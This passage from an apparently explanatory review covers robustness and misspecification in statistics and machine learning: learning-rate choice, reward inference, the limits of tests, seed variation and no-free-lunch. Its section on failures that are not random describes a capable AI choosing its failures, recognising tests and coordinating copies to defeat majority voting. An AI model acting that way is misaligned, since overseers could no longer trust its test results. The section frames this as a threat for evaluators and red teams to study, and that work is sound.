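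This is consistent with the regression experiment, where the gains came at sample sizes that left the posterior spread over many models. But it means a tester can't rely on predictive accuracy to find the right η. In small samples from a simple Gaussian model, McLatchie and colleagues found that cross-validation mostly picked an extreme η that ignored either the data or the prior.

Another common test, the posterior predictive check, simulates data from the fitted model and compares them with the real data. Zafar and Nicholls proposed choosing the learning rate η this way in 2024 and reported promising results on a complex model of how the meanings of words change. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) shows that for the Gaussian linear model, the p-value from their check cannot be used to distinguish learning rates at all. This result is exact for finite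 samples.

Other methods choose η to achieve a target coverage. According to *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026), a 2023 comparison by Wu and Martin found that no method dealt with severe misspecification in every case, though one that targets coverage tended to do well on coverage. But the chosen η can depend on the target, so a user who wants 90% intervals may get a different posterior from the same data than one who wants 99% intervals.

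A tester can also change the model and check whether the conclusion still holds, which Jewson describes as sensitivity analysis. One might replace Gaussian noise with a heavy-tailed distribution, or mix in a small share of contaminated data, and compute the posterior again. If the conclusion changes a lot, the choice of likelihood needs re-examining. The comparison is difficult because a parameter may mean different things in different models, so one option is to compare the models' predictions instead.

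In an inverse problem, a scientist infers a hidden cause from its measured effects, such as the structure of rock from vibrations at the surface. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) presents a way to check whether the ordinary Bayesian analysis of such a problem is adequate, using a second kind of posterior alongside the ordinary one. The paper describes the method as remarkably insensitive to the learning rate, so the user does not have to tune the rate first.

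### Predicting from outside the model family

Mixing models can help when the aim is to predict outcomes. *On Misspecification in Prediction Problems and Robustness via Improper Learning* (Marsden, Duchi and Valiant, 2021) compares learners that must predict with a single member of a family, such as one logistic regression, with learners that may average several members. Both are measured against the best single member.

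Suppose a logistic regression has five features and allows log-odds of up to 25 in either direction, and the true distribution is within a total variation distance of 0.01 of the family. Over a million predictions, a learner restricted to the family has a worst-case regret of order 500, ignoring constants. A learner that averages has a regret of order 70, whatever the true distribution. The first figure comes from a lower bound, so no cleverer way of choosing a single member would avoid it. The difference also grows with the number of predictions n, because one bound rises with √n and the other with log n. (For a fixed limit on the log-odds, the √n growth eventually stops, but the number of examples this takes is exponential in the limit.)

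The reason is that the logistic loss is steep but almost linear for confident wrong predictions, so examples in that region give little information about where the minimum lies. A small amount of misspecification can put examples there. Squared error has the same curvature everywhere, so linear regression is much less affected.

The averaging method, Vovk's Aggregating Algorithm, weights each member of the family by e raised to the power of minus a constant times its past loss. With log loss and a uniform prior, this is ordinary Bayesian prediction, so the regression experiment and this theorem describe the same behaviour. The mixture gets a good log score because it is not restricted to the model, so it may be a poor guide to which parameter value is best.

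Averaging over a whole family takes a lot of computation, even with a polynomial-time approximation. Marsden and colleagues suggest a heuristic that takes less computation. It fits the model to several random subsets, each containing two thirds of the data, and weights the fitted models by their likelihood on all the data. The theorem does not cover this heuristic. In well-behaved problems, the full algorithm's predictions eventually approach those of the single best-fitting member of the family anyway.

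### Inferring rewards from choices

Reward inference uses people's choices to estimate how much they value different outcomes. The usual model is that people choose the better option more often, but not always:

log-odds of choosing A over B = β × (reward of A − reward of B).

At β = 0 the choice is random, and at a high β the person nearly always picks the better option. Researchers call this noisy or Boltzmann rationality. Developers often use a model of this form to train language models on people's comparisons of pairs of answers.

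Suppose raters prefer a polite answer to a rude one 88% of the time and an accurate answer to an inaccurate one 73% of the time, which are log-odds of 2 and 1. If β is 1 in both settings, politeness is worth 2 and accuracy 1.

But raters can spot rudeness quickly, while a factual error may take effort to find. If β is really 4 for politeness and 1 for accuracy, the true differences are 0.5 and 1, so accuracy matters twice as much as politeness. A system trained on the inferred rewards would give up accuracy for politeness when its raters would want the opposite.

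More comparisons of the same two kinds would not reveal the mistake, because the choices determine only the product of β and the reward difference. The model with β = 1 predicts rates of 88% and 73%, and a tester would find the same rates in held-out data.

A new kind of comparison, between a polite but inaccurate answer and a rude but accurate one, could reveal that the model is wrong. If the two rewards add up, the model assigns the polite answer a reward 1 higher than the rude one, so at β = 1 it predicts that 73% of raters will choose the polite answer. The polite answer's true reward is 0.5 lower, so fewer than half of raters will choose it for any positive β.

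Some errors in β are harmless. If β were 4 in both settings, the true differences would be 0.5 and 0.25. The inferred rewards would all be four times too large, but their ranking would be right, and so would any decision that depends only on their relative size.

### How much error a wrong human model causes

Inverse reinforcement learning extends this idea from single choices to sequences of actions. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, examine three standard models of behaviour, which assume that a person acts optimally, is Boltzmann-rational, or earns reward while keeping behaviour as random as possible. Real behaviour is more complicated than any of these models, and the paper characterises exactly how it can differ from each before the inferred reward becomes faulty.

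Short-sightedness is a common departure from Boltzmann rationality. Suppose a person looks only four steps ahead, and so walks to a small reward nearby instead of a much larger one six steps away. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the distant reward can't be worth much. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares learners that know the type of irrationality with learners that always assume Boltzmann rationality. Using the wrong model hurt inference far more than the irrationality itself did. The irrationality sometimes even improved inference for learners that knew its type.

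Results differ on how large the error can become for a given departure from the assumed model. Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one result that agrees with this and another that is more hopeful in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

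The worst-case result concerns continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel. For any data set, assumed model and tolerance, there is a possible human whose behaviour stays within that tolerance of the model in every situation, but whose inferred reward is very wrong. Its squared error exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards.

The proof changes the human's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data. If a driver turned the wheel by 12.3 degrees, adding a very narrow spike of probability at that angle barely changes the driver's overall behaviour, but it can completely change which reward best explains the data. Hong and colleagues consider such a human unlikely in practice because the bias must fall exactly on the recorded actions.

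The average-case result excludes these spikes. It assumes that the log-probability of each action is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters, with curvature of at least c. Roughly, this means that an action that has started to lose favour as a reward rises can't regain it later. Then

expected squared error of the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the human and the model,

where the divergence is Kullback–Leibler and the average covers the situations that the human actually visits. If the model's divergence halves, so does the bound.

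The constant can still be large. In the choice model with β = 1 and reward differences of up to 2, c is at most 0.105, because the curvature is p(1 − p) for a choice made with probability p. A divergence of 0.01 then allows an error of at least 0.44 in the reward. If some choices are as one-sided as 99%, c is at most about 0.01 and the bound allows an error of 1.4 or more. When people nearly always choose the same way, it is hard to tell from their choices how strong their preference is. The concavity assumption can also fail without contrived spikes, as in a simple navigation task described by Hong and colleagues.

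Their bound is also hard to check because it depends on the divergence at the true reward, which a tester knows only in a simulation. In the politeness example, the model with β = 1 fits the observed choices perfectly at its inferred difference of 2. At the true difference of 0.5, it predicts 62% instead of the observed 88%, a divergence of 0.17.

Hong and colleagues ran such simulations in grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game. They varied biases such as short-sightedness and false beliefs about how the controls work, and found that small divergences did not lead to large reward errors when their assumptions were likely to hold. They found the same with a bias derived from real people's play. These results are encouraging for biases of these kinds, but a tester who suspects a different bias would have to simulate that one too.

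An agent can behave badly even when the error in its learned reward is small, because some environments greatly amplify small differences between the learned reward and the true one. For this reason, Hong and colleagues bound the distance between reward parameters rather than the agent's performance. If the agent will act in a new environment, the tester also needs to measure its performance there under the true reward.

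## Judging what a robustness test has shown

Suppose a hospital trains a diagnostic model on 10,000 scans and finds that it misreads 4% of 2,000 other scans. People might use this result to support any of four claims.

- The model has a low error on scans like these.
- The algorithm that trained it usually produces good models from 10,000 such scans.
- The model, or the algorithm, also does well on other kinds of scans.
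- The algorithm's guarantee holds at this hospital, because its assumptions are true there.

The held-out scans directly support only the first claim. The loss on each scan is 0 or 1, so it is bounded, and nobody used these scans to build the model. Hoeffding's inequality for a single rule therefore applies, and with 95% confidence the true error is within about 3 percentage points of 4%. This holds for any kind of model and any training method.

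### Three hundred trials without a failure

The simplest case is a test with no failures. If a system fails 1% of the time, the chance that it passes 300 independent trials is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. A tester who sees no failures in 300 trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. For n trials without a failure, the upper limit is about 3/n, so showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials. A single failure among the 300 raises the limit to 1.6%.

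The trials must be independent, so running the same case again adds nothing if the system always repeats its answer.

The limit also applies only to the distribution that the tester sampled. If the distribution in use is at a total variation distance of 0.05 from the test distribution, the failure rate may be as high as 6%. Even without a shift, the system may fail on every member of a small group. If one patient in 200 has a certain implant, there is a 22% chance that none of the 300 test patients has one.

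### One model or the algorithm behind it

*The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance* (Luo and Barber, 2024) defines an algorithm's error as the average error of the models it would produce from fresh training sets of a given size. A hospital about to use one model doesn't need to know this average, but a researcher who recommends a training method to other hospitals does.

They consider a tester who can run the algorithm as often as necessary, on real or invented data, but cannot read its code. The test must be valid for every algorithm and every distribution. If the algorithm's error is at or above a chosen limit, the test may wrongly certify it at most, say, 5% of the time.

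One such test divides the data into batches. In each batch, the tester trains the algorithm on all but one of the examples and tests the resulting model on the one left out. Each batch is one independent trial of the algorithm, so the zero-failure calculation applies again. Certifying an error below 1% takes about 300 batches without a mistake, or about three million scans if each batch has 10,000 training scans.

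This seems wasteful, since cross-validation could reuse each scan for several models. But Luo and Barber prove that no valid test can do much better. Let N be the total number of examples, n the size of a training set, R the algorithm's error and τ the limit. When N is large, the chance of certifying the algorithm is at most about

0.05 × (1 + (τ − R)/(1 − τ))^(N/n),

if the loss is 0 or 1 and the worst possible rule would get everything wrong. Suppose the algorithm is perfect and the tester only wants to show that it beats a coin toss, so R is 0 and τ is 50%. Five-fold cross-validation trains on 80% of the data, which makes N/n equal to 1.25. The tester then succeeds at most 12% of the time. With four times as much data as one training set needs, the limit rises to 80%.

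Such a test can miss a failure that happens often. Suppose an algorithm returns a useless model whenever its training data include a rare kind of scan, which makes up one scan in 10,000. About 63% of training sets of 10,000 scans contain at least one, so the algorithm usually fails. But a tester with 12,500 scans has a 29% chance of having none of the rare kind, in which case every run looks fine. If the loss has no upper limit, a valid test is no more likely to certify a good algorithm than a bad one.

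The tester can avoid this limit by assuming that the algorithm is stable, meaning that removing one training example hardly changes its predictions, but the assumption has to be strong. If removing an example changes the loss on a new case by β on average, then for an algorithm without randomness, one model's error differs from the algorithm's by at most 2nβ on average. With n = 10,000 and β = 0.000001, that is 2 percentage points, so the tester can learn nearly everything about the algorithm's error by testing one model. But if the tester can assume only that β is at most 2/n, or 0.0002 here, the limit on valid tests is the same as with no stability assumption. Few practical algorithms are known to be stable enough to avoid the limit.

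The same limits apply to comparing two algorithms. Cross-validation can still give a good estimate, but trusting that estimate requires some assumption about how the algorithm behaves on untried training sets. Luo and Barber leave open whether a mild assumption would be enough.

Researchers often compare algorithms after training each one only once. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, simulated such comparisons in medical imaging, assuming that each method's score varies between random seeds with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. With that much variation, a lead of about 1 point was unconvincing however large the test set, and a convincing lead had to exceed 3 points. Their figure for seed variation comes from small data sets, so it may be too high for larger ones.

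### Models with equal scores and different faults

Seed variation can be much larger on shifted data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data. They trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 that differed only in the random seed. They also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier, each starting from the same pretrained network. The table shows average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

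| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |

The ResNet-50 copies' scores differed about twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A copy's score on ordinary images also barely predicted its score on corrupted ones, so picking the copy that scored best on ordinary images would not have found the most robust one.

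The same thing happened with ten models for diagnosing diabetic eye disease, which differed only in some random initial weights. Their performance varied more on images from a camera type missing from the training data. Two of the models gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types, but the reliability of their probabilities clearly differed for the new type.

When a procedure is underspecified, some of the models with top scores may also be robust, and a tester can look for them by training several copies with different seeds and testing each on shifted data. A failure under shift therefore doesn't prove that robustness would have reduced accuracy. The cow and camel example is different because another seed would lead to the same fault.

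These classifiers are old, but newer work has found similar variation in language models. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much predictions differed during training between models with different seeds. The predictions first became more alike, then diverged sharply. Larger models slowly converged again, but smaller ones never did. Predictions differed most on rare words and on content words, such as nouns.

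### Test domains that are not new

A model may do well on a "new" domain because its training data already included examples from it. CLIP, which was trained on images and captions from the web, is much better than earlier classifiers at recognising objects in drawings and paintings. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, tested how much of this ability came from drawings and paintings in the training data. They built a classifier to separate these from natural images and trained CLIP on three sets of 57 million images.

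| Training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on drawings and paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural, with 13 million replaced by drawings and paintings | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random selection from the web | 37.0% | 39.6% |

When CLIP was trained without drawings and paintings, it lost more than half of its accuracy on them. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, which suggests that more natural images alone would not remove it.

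Removing copies of the test images is not enough to prevent this. An earlier study removed near-duplicates from CLIP's training data and found that the model still generalised well. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that the study's data still contained at least around 11 million drawings and paintings. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) distinguishes exact copies of test examples, examples with the same meaning, and examples from the same distribution. All three can raise a score, but a search for duplicates finds only the first.

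A model can fail in a domain even when its training data included that domain. In the controlled experiments of *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025), adding a domain to the training data did not always help CLIP recognise kinds of objects that it had not seen in that domain.

With large models, a tester often can't find out what was in the training data. Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, asks what a test can show if the model may have trained on every example in it. The model could have memorised those examples and fail on everything else. Talwar proves that a tester who sees only the model's outputs on the test set can evaluate the model accurately only if a fairly small number of distinct inputs make up nearly all of the distribution.

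Some real distributions are like this. In a collection of 4.2 billion words from Reddit, 10,000 distinct words accounted for nearly 93% of the total, so a tester could check most of what a text-to-speech system will have to pronounce. Similarly, a test of a transit agency's chatbot should include "How much is a monthly pass?" even if the question was in its training data, because leaving out such questions would make the test less realistic. But almost every medical scan is different, so a hospital needs fresh scans to test on.

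Fresh inputs without labels can sometimes be enough if the correct answers follow a known rule. For example, suppose the correct answers form a linear function, so that f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r). A tester can check whether the model's answers to new inputs satisfy this equation, then use the old labelled examples to check that the model has learned the right linear function.

### No free lunch

People sometimes cite the no-free-lunch theorem as proof that every gain in generality requires a loss elsewhere. The original version, by David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer in the 1990s, concerns a finite number of possible inputs with yes/no labels. If every possible labelling of the inputs is equally likely, any learning algorithm trained on a sample that leaves some inputs unseen has an expected error of exactly 1/2 on those unseen inputs.

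For example, three yes/no features describe eight kinds of papaya. After a learner has tasted six of them, four labellings of the other two are possible. Whatever it predicts, it is right about both kinds in one labelling, about one kind in two labellings, and about neither in one.

The no-free-lunch result depends on giving every labelling the same weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) point out in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, because the labels already seen then carry no information about the others. Wolpert argued that anyone who prefers one algorithm must show that the real world favours it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that he has not justified the equal weights either.

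They defend a weaker statement that needs no weights. For every algorithm that uses only data, there is a problem on which it does badly and another algorithm does well. In the textbook version by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, the sample covers at most half of the possible inputs, the first algorithm has an expected error of at least 1/4, and the second makes no errors. ERM's guarantee is consistent with this because it is relative to a hypothesis class the user has to supply.

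Neither version of the theorem shows that a useful gain must reduce performance on any real task. Under the original theorem, an algorithm could gain 20 percentage points on one problem in a million and lose 0.00002 points on each of the others. No user would notice that loss if the other problems all had random labels.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) present evidence in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real problems are a tiny and unusual part of all possible problems. They measure a data set's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. If 10,000 yes/no labels are random, the chance that any program can shorten them by 100 bits or more is at most 2⁻⁹⁹. Yet neural networks greatly compressed the labels of most of the real data sets tested. Networks designed for images even learned from tables of airline delays and advert clicks, which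 have no spatial structure.

One algorithm that prefers simple rules may therefore do well on a wide range of real tasks. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, had already argued for such a universal preference on theoretical grounds. But these arguments concern new cases from the training distribution, and Goldblum and colleagues explicitly set aside failures on shifted data. A claim that robustness to some shift involves a trade-off needs its own proof, like the one for ERM with a large density ratio.

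### Proofs and benchmark scores

A worst-case lower bound means that every algorithm of some type does badly on at least one problem, so good scores on a hundred other problems do not contradict it. Greedy bandit algorithms did well in Bietti and colleagues' comparison, but they can settle permanently on the worse of two arms. Good scores can still show that hard problems are rare among data sets like those in the benchmark.

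To decide whether a lower bound matters, a user has to look at the hard problem in its proof. For convex sets, the proof used a long list of points with random labels, and few real data sets look like that. For ERM under covariate shift, it used a function that is very wrong in one small region, and a flexible network might well learn one. The size of the problem also matters, since even an exponential bound can be tiny for 100 features.

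A proved guarantee has the opposite limitation. The proof shows that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but it provides no evidence that a particular data set satisfies them. A tester-learner can partly address this by certifying its result on the training distribution. Otherwise, the user needs a reason to believe the assumptions, such as knowledge of how the hospital collected its scans.

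Experiments can't confirm the guarantee either, because an algorithm may do well even when its assumptions are false. But if its error clearly exceeds the guaranteed limit on simulated data that satisfy every assumption, there is a mistake in the proof, the program or the simulation.

### Failures that are not random

All these calculations treat failures as random events. UK AISI's alignment team questions this for advanced AI systems. The team hopes to prove that certain training methods, given enough resources, produce systems that are honest in all but a small share ε of cases. Standard learning theory assumes that the exceptions are spread randomly over the data. The team's worst case for safety is a capable model that can control when it fails.

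Suppose 100 of a system's next million tasks are critical. If it fails at random on 1% of tasks, it will fail on about one critical task. If it chooses its failures, it can fail on all 100 and still have a failure rate of only 0.01%. A tester who samples 300 of the million tasks at random would then have a 97% chance of seeing no failures.

Chosen failures also weaken common precautions such as majority voting. If three copies of a system each fail independently on 1% of questions, a majority fails on only about 0.03%, but copies that coordinate can all fail on the same 1%.

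Average-case evidence can still limit how often a system fails in use, even if the system chooses when to fail. Let t be the total variation distance between the distributions of everything the system can observe in the test and in use. If the system does not change between the two, its failure rate in use is at most its failure rate in the test plus t. But if a date or a file name reveals which tasks are tests, t is close to 1 and the bound is useless. Even when t is small, the bound covers only how often the system fails, not how much harm each failure does.

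Average error is therefore most useful for judging ordinary mistakes and uses where no single failure is very harmful. For other uses, UK AISI's team wants to combine proofs with several kinds of experiment. In one kind, a "red team" trains a model to have harmful goals. Other researchers then apply a safety method without knowing what the red team did, and measure how much of the harmful behaviour is left. This tests the method against people trying to defeat it, but success against one red team doesn't guarantee success against a more capable system.

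### A checklist for claimed trade-offs

When a paper claims that an algorithm must give something up to become more general, or that it gives up nothing, a reader can check the following.

1. Decide whether the claim is about one model, an algorithm, other distributions or a guarantee, and whether the evidence is of the same kind.
2. Write down what becomes more general and what gets worse, such as accuracy, the amount of data, running time or the number of refusals.
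3. Find out whether the loss comes from a lower bound, a comparison of two upper bounds or an experiment. Two upper bounds may differ only because one proof is weaker.
4. For a lower bound, look at which algorithms it covers, what unproven assumptions it uses, and whether its hard case could occur in practice.
5. For an experiment, check that the baseline had the same data and tuning, and that the difference is larger than the variation between seeds.
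6. Ask whether the model could have met the test domain in pretraining.
7. Consider whether the system could recognise the test, and how much harm its worst failure could do.
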